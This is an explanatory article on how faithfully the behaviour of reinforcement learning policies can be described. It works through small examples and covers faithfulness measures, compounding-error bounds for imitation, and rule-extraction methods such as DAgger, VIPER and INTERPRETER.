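# How faithfully can the behaviour of reinforcement learning policies be described, compared with other deep networks?

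## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and what is it compared with?

A reinforcement learning policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer system has learned from reward. A backgammon program uses one to choose its moves, and a robot can use one to decide when to return to its charger. In most current systems the rule is a deep neural network, a calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. People can learn almost nothing about how the system will behave by reading those numbers, so researchers look for shorter descriptions, such as a page of if-then rules or a statement of the goal the system pursues. A description is faithful if it matches what the policy does, or how it does it, over a stated range of situations.

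Policies may be easier to describe than other deep networks, because a policy often has only a few actions to choose from and its designers know the reward it was trained to maximize. Testing this requires defining "policies" and "other deep networks", which overlap far more than the terms suggest.

### Neural networks and supervised learning

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one intermediate layer is then

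h = max(0, W₁x + b₁),  y = W₂h + b₂

where x is the input (the pixels of a photograph, say), y is the output, and the W's and b's hold the weights and constants. A deep network stacks many such layers. Without the non-linear step the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum, which anyone could read.

Training sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and a loss function L that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight w changed slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, with a small step size η: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w. The trainer repeats this over many examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that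 although fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, the trained network has millions of weights.

### Reinforcement learning, with a small example

The introductory chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning by the feedback the learner gets. No one tells a reinforcement learner the correct action. It has to try actions to find out which bring reward, and an action may affect the next situation as well as the immediate reward.

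The formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent (the learner) observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment answers with a reward r, which is a single number, and with a new state s′, according to transition probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state; a deterministic policy simply names one action per state. The return is the total reward that follows, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

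G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For a given policy, the value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with only two states, in which a robot collects empty cans in an office and its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. If it searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat, in which case the robot receives a penalty of 3 and is rescued, and the battery is high again. The chapter leaves most of the quantities as symbols. Suppose that a search brings in 3 cans on average and a wait 1, that a search leaves the charge level unchanged with probability 0.6, and that γ is 0.5 (a steep discount, which keeps the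 arithmetic short).

Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Recharging earns nothing and leads to a high battery one step later, so V(low) = 0.5 × V(high). Searching on a high battery earns 3 and then leads to high or low, so V(high) = 3 + 0.5 × [0.6 × V(high) + 0.4 × V(low)]. The solution is V(high) = 5 and V(low) = 2.5, and the Q-function follows from it:

| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
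|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 3.5 | not available |
| Low | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

When the battery is low, recharging has the lowest immediate reward of the three actions (0, compared with an average of 0.6 for searching and 1 for waiting), but it has the highest Q-value because it leads to more reward later. In both states the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, so no other policy has a higher expected return.

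The robot does not need to know any of these probabilities in advance. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, keeps an estimate for each entry of the table and corrects it after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If all the estimates start at zero and η is 0.1, a robot that searches on a low battery and runs flat lowers its estimate for that choice to −0.3. Given enough trials of every action, and a step size that shrinks suitably, the estimates settle on the table above.

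The finished policy fits on one line, and that line describes it completely and faithfully. Writing out a policy this way becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, according to *Introduction*, and no program could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. In the early 1990s Gerry Tesauro combined a learning rule of this general kind with a neural network, which could apply what it had learned in one position to similar ones, and the program eventually played better than the best human players. Networks are now used wherever the states are too many or too finely graded for a table. A network may estimate the Q-function, in which case the agent takes the highest-scoring action, or it may output the action probabilities directly.

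### Policy classes

A policy class is a family of rules from which training picks one. The robot's table belongs to the simplest class. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the three scores are:

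- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at v = 0.02 gets scores of about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. With the velocity reversed, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can check this with a pocket calculator and see that the strategy at those speeds is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

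A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature ("is the battery low?"), whose answers lead down a branch to an action. In an oblique tree, the questions are about weighted sums of features. A program is more general than either, since it may contain loops and memory.

How readable a policy is depends on more than whether it is a tree or a network. Kohler and colleagues rewrote policies of several classes as step-by-step Python programs, then measured each program's size and the time it took to compute an action. Trees were faster than networks, but a network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree uses only one branch at each step while its program contains all of them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) considers only trees, on the ground that studies with human subjects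 have consistently found them easier to interpret than neural policies. That may well be right for small trees, but the paper is about pruning trees derived from neural networks, which suggests that such trees are often too large to read comfortably.

### Three comparisons under one phrase

A policy is a function that chooses an agent's actions, and a neural network is one way to represent that function. Most current policies are deep networks, so the two categories overlap. Comparing policies with deep networks can therefore mean any of three comparisons, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

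One comparison is between a simple policy class, such as short tables or shallow trees, and a deep network. The simple policy is easier to read, but that is because of the form in which the rule is written, and the same would be true of a shallow tree that sorts photographs.

Another comparison keeps the network and changes the training signal, with reward on one side and labels or text on the other. The difference is smaller than it sounds. A classifier's training typically moves the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of the correct label, ∇ log π(label|x). REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods for training a policy directly, moves them along

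(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

where a is an action that the network itself has just sampled, R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the reward to be expected from that state. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. The machinery inside the network is the same in both cases. What changes is where the target comes from, and also where the data come from, because a network that learns by acting partly determines which states it will learn from.

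The policy class also doesn't determine the training signal. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a decision tree directly on reward, with no neural network to copy. Kohler and colleagues trained some of their small networks only on labels, which were the actions of an already trained policy.

A policy also differs from a classifier in use, because it acts in a closed loop, where each action changes the states it will meet next. A robot that takes a wrong turn finds itself in a different corridor, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. In a closed loop, a small mismatch between a policy and its description can therefore grow. Kohler and colleagues note a burden on people too, since an operator may have to read a policy again at every step until the episode ends.

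The comparison between policy classes is the least informative one for someone who has a trained network and wants to predict its behaviour. It is harder but more useful to ask whether deep networks are easier to describe faithfully when they are trained on reward or act in a closed loop.

### Language models as policies

A language model is a network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its first stage of training is close to supervised learning, with the actual next token of a human-written text as the label. After this stage, the model already has the form of a policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. In this setup, the reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends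 its response, when the whole response receives its score. The transition only appends the new token to the text.

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on making such training more stable, also describes an alternative formulation in which the entire response counts as one action and the episode ends after a single step. Under that formulation, a chatbot that answers one question is hardly in a closed loop, even though every token it writes becomes part of its next input.

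A language model is a policy in a closed loop, by any definition, once it can act on something outside the text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the one-response case as a degenerate decision process and contrasts it with agents that work over many steps, call tools such as a search engine, and see only part of the world's state. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The model receives a goal and an observation, writes out some reasoning, and produces an action. The environment executes the action and returns the next observation. Such a model has learned from both text and reward, which makes it hard to place in a comparison between policies and other networks.

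| System | Form of the rule | Training signal | Do its outputs change its later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | Deep network | Labels | No |
| Tesauro's backgammon program | Neural network | Reward | Yes |
| Vos and Verwer's tree | Decision tree | Reward | Yes |
| Kohler and colleagues' small networks | Neural network | Another policy's actions, as labels | Yes |
| Chatbot that gives one reply | Deep network | Text, then reward | Only through its own earlier tokens |
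| Language-model agent with tools | Deep network | Text, then reward | Yes |

Systems of this last sort are now commercial products. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, names reinforcement learning alongside pre-training and alignment as the research behind the model. It also reports leading results on computer use and software engineering, which both involve long chains of actions. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements that made the model better aligned. Anyone who claims that policies are easy to describe ought therefore to specify whether the claim covers systems like these, since much of the evidence comes from far smaller ones. The largest state in Kohler and colleagues' experiments consists of 452 numbers and comes from a version of the Atari game Breakout that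 lists the objects on the screen, whereas the state of a language-model agent can be a whole codebase and everything the agent has done to it so far.

### Kinds of description

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single action. The explanations also take different forms. Distillation fits a readable model, such as a tree or a program, to the original policy's outputs. Formal verification leaves the policy unchanged and proves that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A person can also watch selected examples of the policy at work, or look at heat maps that mark the parts of an input that seem to have influenced an action. A summary by goal describes the policy by the reward it appears to pursue. Work on internal mechanisms looks for the calculations inside the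 network that produce an action. For language models, the model's own written reasoning is another possible explanation. A policy can also be described by how it was trained, including the code, data and settings used and the course of the particular training run. Data attribution estimates how the behaviour would have differed with different training data.

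## What makes a description of a policy faithful?

A description of a policy is faithful if it accurately describes the policy itself. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand, and an explanation plausible if people find it convincing. A description can have any one of these three qualities without the others.

### Simulatable, plausible and faithful

The usual definition of simulatability comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016): a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single output. Program size and computing time, which Kohler and colleagues measured, are proxies for these two quantities. Lipton argues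 that no class of model is inherently interpretable, since a compact network can be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the definition and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A policy can be simulatable even when its long-run behaviour is hard to predict. Anyone with a calculator can work out the next action of the linear Mountain Car policy, but to work out where the car will be fifty steps later, they would also have to simulate the slope, the engine and gravity.

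*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and argues that human opinion can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so the highlights would help them make better decisions despite having no connection with how the model reached its answers.

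*Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) describes networks that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The description sorted situations by ten readable conditions, such as "pole falling left" or "cart near the middle", and recorded the action each network took most often in each situation. People could judge whether the resulting explanations made sense, but not whether they reflected the network's behaviour. So the researchers used the description to choose the actions in place of the network. In a high percentage of runs, the pole fell or the cart left the track.

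They concluded that the ten conditions could not express a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. After they added two conditions for this case, the description succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the networks. It still had a cluster of failures between about steps 25 and 50, which the networks largely lacked. The revised description therefore matches the networks' failure rate much better than the timing of their failures.

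### Outputs and computation

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of a model's reasoning, whereas Climent and colleagues tested only behaviour, which is much easier to measure. If the description can make decisions, as a decision tree can, a tester counts how often they match the model's. If it is a sentence or a picture, the tester can show people the input and the description, ask them to predict the model's decision, and count how often they are right.

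Two models can make the same predictions without reasoning in the same way, so matching a policy's outputs is not enough to make a description faithful. For example, one program can multiply single-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of 100 entries, and another can do it by repeated addition. Their outputs are identical for single-digit numbers, but only the second program can compute 12 × 7, which is not in the table. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way as one behind much of the work they review, and leave its merits open.

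A description that matches a policy's outputs can be used to predict what the policy will do in the range of states where someone has checked the description. One that also matches the policy's computation may work outside that range, but it is much harder to obtain and test.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would prefer researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which inputs. Their argument doesn't apply to a policy small enough to write out in full, like that of the can-collecting robot. For any larger policy, a claim of faithfulness means little without a stated range of states and a measure of faithfulness.

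### The range of states

The linear Mountain Car policy, which seemed to push the car in whichever direction it was already moving, shows how much depends on the range. At position p = −0.5 the three scores depend only on the velocity v:

- push left: 0.0905 − 30.830v
- no push: −0.5275 + 22.592v
- push right: 0.4355 + 8.237v

| Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
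| 0.01 (moving right) | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.52 | Push right |
| −0.01 (moving left) | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.35 | Push left |
| −0.005 (moving left) | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | Push right |

At velocities of 0.01 and −0.01 the policy does "push the way you are moving". At −0.005 the car is rolling left and the policy pushes right, so the summary fails. The switch comes where the scores for left and right are equal:

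0.0905 − 30.830v = 0.4355 + 8.237v, so v = −0.345 / 39.067 ≈ −0.0088

There is another exception at high speed. Above a velocity of about 0.067, the "no push" score is the largest, so the policy lets the car coast.

The summary's agreement rate depends on which velocities the tester tries, even though the policy and the summary stay the same. The summary is wrong for velocities from −0.0088 to 0. If the tester spreads velocities evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, that stretch is 22% of the range, so the agreement rate is 78%. The rate rises to 93% between −0.06 and 0.06, and drops to 12% between −0.01 and 0. The tester can't dismiss slow speeds as rare, because a car that rocks back and forth passes through zero velocity every time it turns round.

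Position also matters, because the boundary between pushing left and pushing right lies at v = 0.0443p + 0.0133. At p = −0.3 the boundary is almost exactly zero, and the summary gives the correct direction. At p = −1 the boundary is −0.031, so a car rolling left at 0.03 still gets a push to the right. A tester who had tried the summary only at p = −0.3 would have missed this error.

### The measure

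There are several ways to score a description even when the range is fixed. A tester can use the agreement rate, or run the description as a policy and compare returns, or ask whether a property proved of one policy also holds for the other. The can-collecting robot, which searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, is small enough to compare all three. Here are two inaccurate descriptions of it, with the same probabilities and discount as before:

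| Policy | States where it matches the robot | Return from a high battery | Can the battery run flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | 2 of 2 | 5 | No |
| Search when high, wait when low | 1 of 2 | 4.86 | No |
| Always search | 1 of 2 | 4.93 | Yes |

The two descriptions have the same agreement rate. "Always search" gives a return closer to the robot's, but it lets the battery run flat, which the robot never does. It is therefore the better description for forecasting the return, but it would badly mislead someone who has to rescue stranded robots.

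### How small errors grow

Suppose a simpler policy, the student, is fitted to imitate a teacher and picks the teacher's action 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it completes a 200-step episode without deviating is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The same per-step agreement rate could come from a student that deviates exactly twice in every episode, or from one that copies the teacher perfectly in 99 episodes and disagrees at every step of the hundredth.

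In a closed loop, one deviation can also lead to others, by taking the student into states that the teacher never visits and where nobody has checked the student. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage. Let an episode last T steps, let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's average error rate on the states the teacher visits. In the worst case, the first disagreement takes the student off the teacher's path for good, and every step from then on incurs the maximum penalty of 1.

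The derivation is short. Write εₜ for the student's error rate on the teacher's states at step t. Until they first disagree, student and teacher follow the same path, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ. It can cost at most T − t + 1, the number of steps left. The expected extra cost is therefore no more than

ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

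because the error rates average to ε. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the sum is about half of that. With T = 200 and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 40 out of a possible 200. A description of a classifier with the same error rate would get 0.2 of 200 photographs wrong on average.

Errors do grow this way in a case that Ross and colleagues cite from Kääriäinen (2006), where a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. For example, in a sequence with two symbols, a wrong symbol could make all the following ones wrong until another error flips the sequence back. By the formula Ross and colleagues quote, a predictor that is right 99% of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 76 mistakes in 200 steps when it has to continue from its own output.

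Ross and colleagues obtain a different bound by measuring ε on the states that the student itself reaches. Their argument considers episodes in which the student plays the first few steps and the teacher finishes. Moving the handover one step later gives the student one more action, in a state that it reached itself. The cost rises only if student and teacher disagree there, and then by at most u, the largest increase that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. After T such changes the student plays the whole episode, and the extra cost is at most uTε.

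Whether this is an improvement depends on the environment. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with episode length. With u = 3, T = 200 and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.6. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically. The two versions of ε can also differ, because a student that scores well on the teacher's states may score badly on its own.

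For a description that people only read, the teacher's states may be the right ones to use. If the teacher stays in control and an operator uses the student's rules to anticipate the teacher's next action, the teacher's actions determine which states come up. The student's states matter once the student takes control, or once the operator uses its rules to predict an entire episode in advance.

### A revision, and its limit

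*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a student imitating a teacher from recordings can often avoid a loss of return that grows quadratically with episode length, which researchers had long thought unavoidable. Instead of the error rate per step, the analysis uses ρ, the probability that student and teacher disagree at least once in an episode. If the return of an episode lies between 0 and R, the student's expected return is at most Rρ below the teacher's. The tester can measure ρ on either policy's states and get the same value, because the two policies follow the same path until they first disagree.

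If we know only ε, we get the quadratic bound again, because ρ can be as large as Tε and R as large as T. Much of the problem therefore comes from averaging errors over steps, which hides how they are distributed over episodes.

The choice of loss in training matters too. Instead of counting wrong actions, one can penalise the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Added up over an episode, these penalties measure how improbable the student finds the teacher's whole sequence of actions, so the training fits episodes rather than isolated steps. For a teacher that always takes the same action in a given state, and n recorded episodes, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss of return is at most

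8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the student could have been. For a million candidates, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 1.4% of R, whether an episode lasts 20 steps or 2,000. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agree with the theory, in that the students' shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode once the reward was scaled to a fixed range.

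The result assumes that the teacher is itself one of the candidates, but few readable descriptions satisfy this assumption. A tree with thirty questions, for example, usually can't reproduce a large network exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the assumption fails, such as when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They construct cases in which some available student has a squared distance of at most ε² from the teacher, measured over whole episodes (this ε is a distance, not an error rate), but training with the logarithmic penalty produces a student whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²T until it levels off. No method that adds up a loss step by step can avoid this in the worst case. A method that compares whole episodes can, but it needs an impractical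 amount of computation.

These are worst cases, and a particular tree may drift much less. Still, the older warning seems the safer default when a description is much simpler than the policy. It also fits what Kohler and colleagues observed: students fitted only to the teacher's states tended to do worse than students also trained on states they reached themselves.

### Agreement and return can rank descriptions in opposite orders

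All of these bounds allow for the worst error a student could make. In practice, some errors are harmless and others are disastrous. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) constructed an extreme example of this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*.

With T = 30, their example amounts to a corridor with positions from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. At position −8 a step down leads to a reward of 30. The right-hand end of the corridor gives a reward of 30 − α, which is 29.5 if α = 0.5, and the left-hand end gives nothing. The best policy is to walk left as far as −8 and step down. Consider two very simple students, "always go left" and "always go right":

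| Student | Disagreement with the best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/30 | 0 |
| Always right | 29/30 | 29.5 |

"Always left" matches the best policy until it reaches −8, then walks past the exit and earns nothing. "Always right" goes the wrong way from the start but loses only half a point. The proof by Bastani and colleagues divides the number of disagreements by the full 30 steps, although both walks end after 10. Dividing by the steps taken gives disagreement rates of 1/10 for "always left" and 9/10 for "always right", which leaves the ranking unchanged.

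Position −8 is a critical state, one in which a wrong action loses much of the remaining return. The Q-function of the best policy measures this loss. At −8, stepping down is worth 30 and going left is worth 0, so the single error of "always left" loses 30. "Always right" makes nine errors. The first eight lose nothing, because there is still time to turn round, and the last, the step from 8 to 9, loses 0.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that losses calculated this way, added up along the student's own path, always equal the difference in return between the student and the best policy.

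Which student is more faithful depends on what we want to predict. "Always left" predicts nearly all of the agent's moves correctly but gets the outcome completely wrong, while "always right" predicts the return almost exactly but gets nearly every action wrong. So when researchers report that extracted rules score as well as the original network, they have shown that the rules make a good policy, but this is weak evidence that the rules describe what the network does.

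### What this means for the comparison with classifiers

If a description of a photograph classifier matches it on 99% of a fair sample of photographs, we can expect about one mismatch in every hundred future photographs from the same source, since a mismatch on one photograph doesn't affect the next. With the same 99% agreement for a policy, we would also need to know whose actions led to the tested states, how the errors are spread across episodes, and whether any occur in critical states. A description of a policy therefore needs more testing, and a more careful statement of its scope, to support an equally strong claim.

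Like policies, classifiers make some errors that do more harm than others. Missing a tumour, for example, is worse than mistaking one breed of dog for another. Using a classifier can also change its future inputs. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct on past data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less treatment and the prediction would have become false.

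A closed loop does not always make a policy harder to describe. In an environment where the agent can recover from almost any mistake, a crude description may often get individual actions wrong and still predict the return well. Describing a policy to within a few percent of its return could then be easier than describing a classifier to the same accuracy, even if predicting every action in an episode remained infeasible.

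None of these difficulties comes from training on reward. The results of Rohatgi and colleagues on growing errors also apply to a language model trained only to predict the next token. In this respect, a language model partway through a long answer is more like the Mountain Car policy than like a photograph classifier.

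## How is a neural policy turned into readable rules?

Most methods for extracting rules use the trained network as a teacher. They record its actions in many states and fit a readable model, the student, to those records. The methods differ mainly in which states they record, how they weight those states, and what kind of student they fit.

### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. The teacher plays some episodes, and the student is trained on the recorded state-action pairs, using supervised learning, to predict the teacher's action from the state. The record contains only states that the teacher visits, so a student that drifts from the teacher's path has no examples for the states it reaches.

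DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", fills this gap. It comes from the paper by Ross and colleagues that supplied the bounds in the previous section. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher plays a few episodes, and the program fits a first student to its actions.
2. The student plays. For every state it reaches, the program looks up the action that the teacher would have taken there.
3. The program adds these new pairs to all the old ones and fits a new student to the whole collection.
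4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the program keeps the best student.

DAgger needs to be able to query the teacher about any state at any time. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, consider this the main drawback of such methods. It matters little to anyone who has the network on disk, but it rules out DAgger for someone who has only old recordings. Their method works from a fixed set of recordings. It penalises the student for departing from the teacher's action probabilities and rewards it for choosing actions with a high advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). A linear student can't copy everything a network does, so it should at least copy the decisions that matter most. In their example of financial trading, it hardly matters most of the time whether one buys, and a few large price movements account for most of the profit.

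### Q-DAgger and the weight of a state

DAgger counts every wrong action equally. Bastani and colleagues proposed Q-DAgger, which uses the teacher's Q-function to count errors by what they cost. The exact cost of the student's action in state s is V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π is the student and V and Q belong to the teacher. This is hard to minimise directly, so Q-DAgger multiplies an ordinary penalty for wrong actions by a weight for each state:

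w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The minimum runs over all actions, so w(s) is the loss from taking the worst action once and then following the teacher's policy. For the can-collecting robot, the weight is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 when the battery is high and 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25 when it is low. A mistake on a high battery therefore counts six times as much as one on a low battery.

The weight is crude because it assumes the student takes the worst action, whatever it would really do. In the corridor example from the previous section, stepping down anywhere except at position −8 ends the walk with no reward. Every position from −8 to 8 therefore gets the full weight of 30, and the weighted count of errors still favours "always left", which earns no reward. Bastani and colleagues prove that their loss ranks the two students correctly, but the proof applies only to the exact cost, not to this weight.

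### VIPER

VIPER, from the same 2018 paper by Bastani and colleagues, adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. It keeps DAgger's loop, but before each fit it draws a new training set from all the pairs collected so far, choosing each pair with probability proportional to w(s). If the robot's two battery levels appear equally often in the collected pairs, about six out of seven drawn pairs will have a high battery.

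A standard algorithm called CART then grows a tree from the drawn examples. It tries every threshold on every feature, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its examples. VIPER returns the best tree from all the rounds. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and sampled 10 games in each.

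For networks that output action probabilities and have no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q. If we take V(s) to be the largest of these logarithms, a state where the teacher gives its two actions probabilities of 98% and 2% has a weight of about 3.9, and a state with 55% and 45% has a weight of about 0.2. The weight then depends on the teacher's confidence, which may not accurately reflect how much the choice of action matters.

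### The guarantee, and why trees fall outside it

Theorem 2.2 in the paper concerns Q-DAgger. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the students from the N rounds satisfies

return of student ≥ return of teacher − Tε − (a remainder)

Here T is the length of an episode, and ε is the average weighted error per step of the best available student, chosen in hindsight and measured on all the states the students visited. The remainder grows with T only through logarithmic factors.

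DAgger's bound from the previous section, uTε, weights every error as heavily as the worst possible mistake, even if the student never makes that mistake. In Q-DAgger's bound, a critical state adds to ε only if the student chooses the wrong action there.

The theorem requires on the order of w²T² log(1/δ) rounds, where w is the largest weight. If one mistake could lose all 200 points of a 200-step episode, w²T² would be 1.6 billion. In practice, the theorem is more useful as a reason to weight states than as a guarantee about any particular student.

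Even this argument is only suggestive for trees. The proof requires a learning algorithm whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed student in hindsight. DAgger uses algorithms that get this guarantee by relying on a convex loss, where going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A tree's loss is not convex, because moving a threshold slightly may change nothing or may flip the action in many states. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm with the required guarantee exists for trees, and VIPER refits a tree with CART in each round as a heuristic.

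CART can fail badly because it chooses one question at a time. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, included a task designed to show this. Each state is a point on a plane, and the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds (an "exclusive or" rule). Neither condition is informative alone, so CART can't identify either as a good first question. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's trees with three levels of questions scored 0.34, while Vos and Verwer found trees of the same size that scored 1.

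### The size of VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues reported these results in 2018:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong with one paddle | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, from symbolic features | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. Nodes include both questions and leaves, so the cart-pole tree asks a single question.

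On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 to reach the full score of 21. DAgger without weights needed 3,459 and 7,967. This suggests that a short description can capture most of a policy's performance, but capturing the rest requires a much longer one.

A later experiment casts doubt on the tenfold saving. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, extracted trees for Atari Pong with both methods and found that trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well on average. They suggest several possible reasons, including that they used a different kind of question in the trees and limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The advantage of weighting may therefore depend on how the trees are fitted.

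The larger trees are probably too long for anyone to understand as a whole. At one line per node and 50 lines per page, the Pong tree takes up about 15 pages and the half-cheetah tree about 195. Tracing one decision is much less work. If the trees were well balanced, it would take at most nine questions to reach any of the Pong tree's 385 leaves, and at most thirteen to reach any of the half-cheetah tree's 4,879. In Lipton's terms, a single output may be simulatable while the model as a whole is not. A reader could explain one movement of the half-cheetah after it happened, but would struggle to tell from the printout what the robot does in general.

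Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them much faster than about networks, rather than to make policies readable. A tree of 769 nodes is small for such proofs. VIPER is good evidence that neural policies have readable equivalents for cart-pole and the simplified Pong, but weak evidence for the half-cheetah.

### Programs with better questions

Decision trees grow large partly because an ordinary tree can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number. To determine whether the ball is above the paddle, it has to test whether the ball is above 50 and the paddle is below 50, then repeat this at many other heights, approximating a diagonal line with a staircase. If the tree could test the difference between the two heights, it would need only one test.

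INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues' method, adds all such differences between pairs of features and converts the finished tree into a Python program of if-else statements. The object list for the submarine game Seaquest contains 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first removes the numbers that never change, leaving 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. They also matched their teacher on half-cheetah, where VIPER had needed thousands of nodes, but VIPER had a different teacher, so the comparison is loose. The programs failed on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. In Tennis, no 64-node program equalled the network, but two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better than a single 64-node program.

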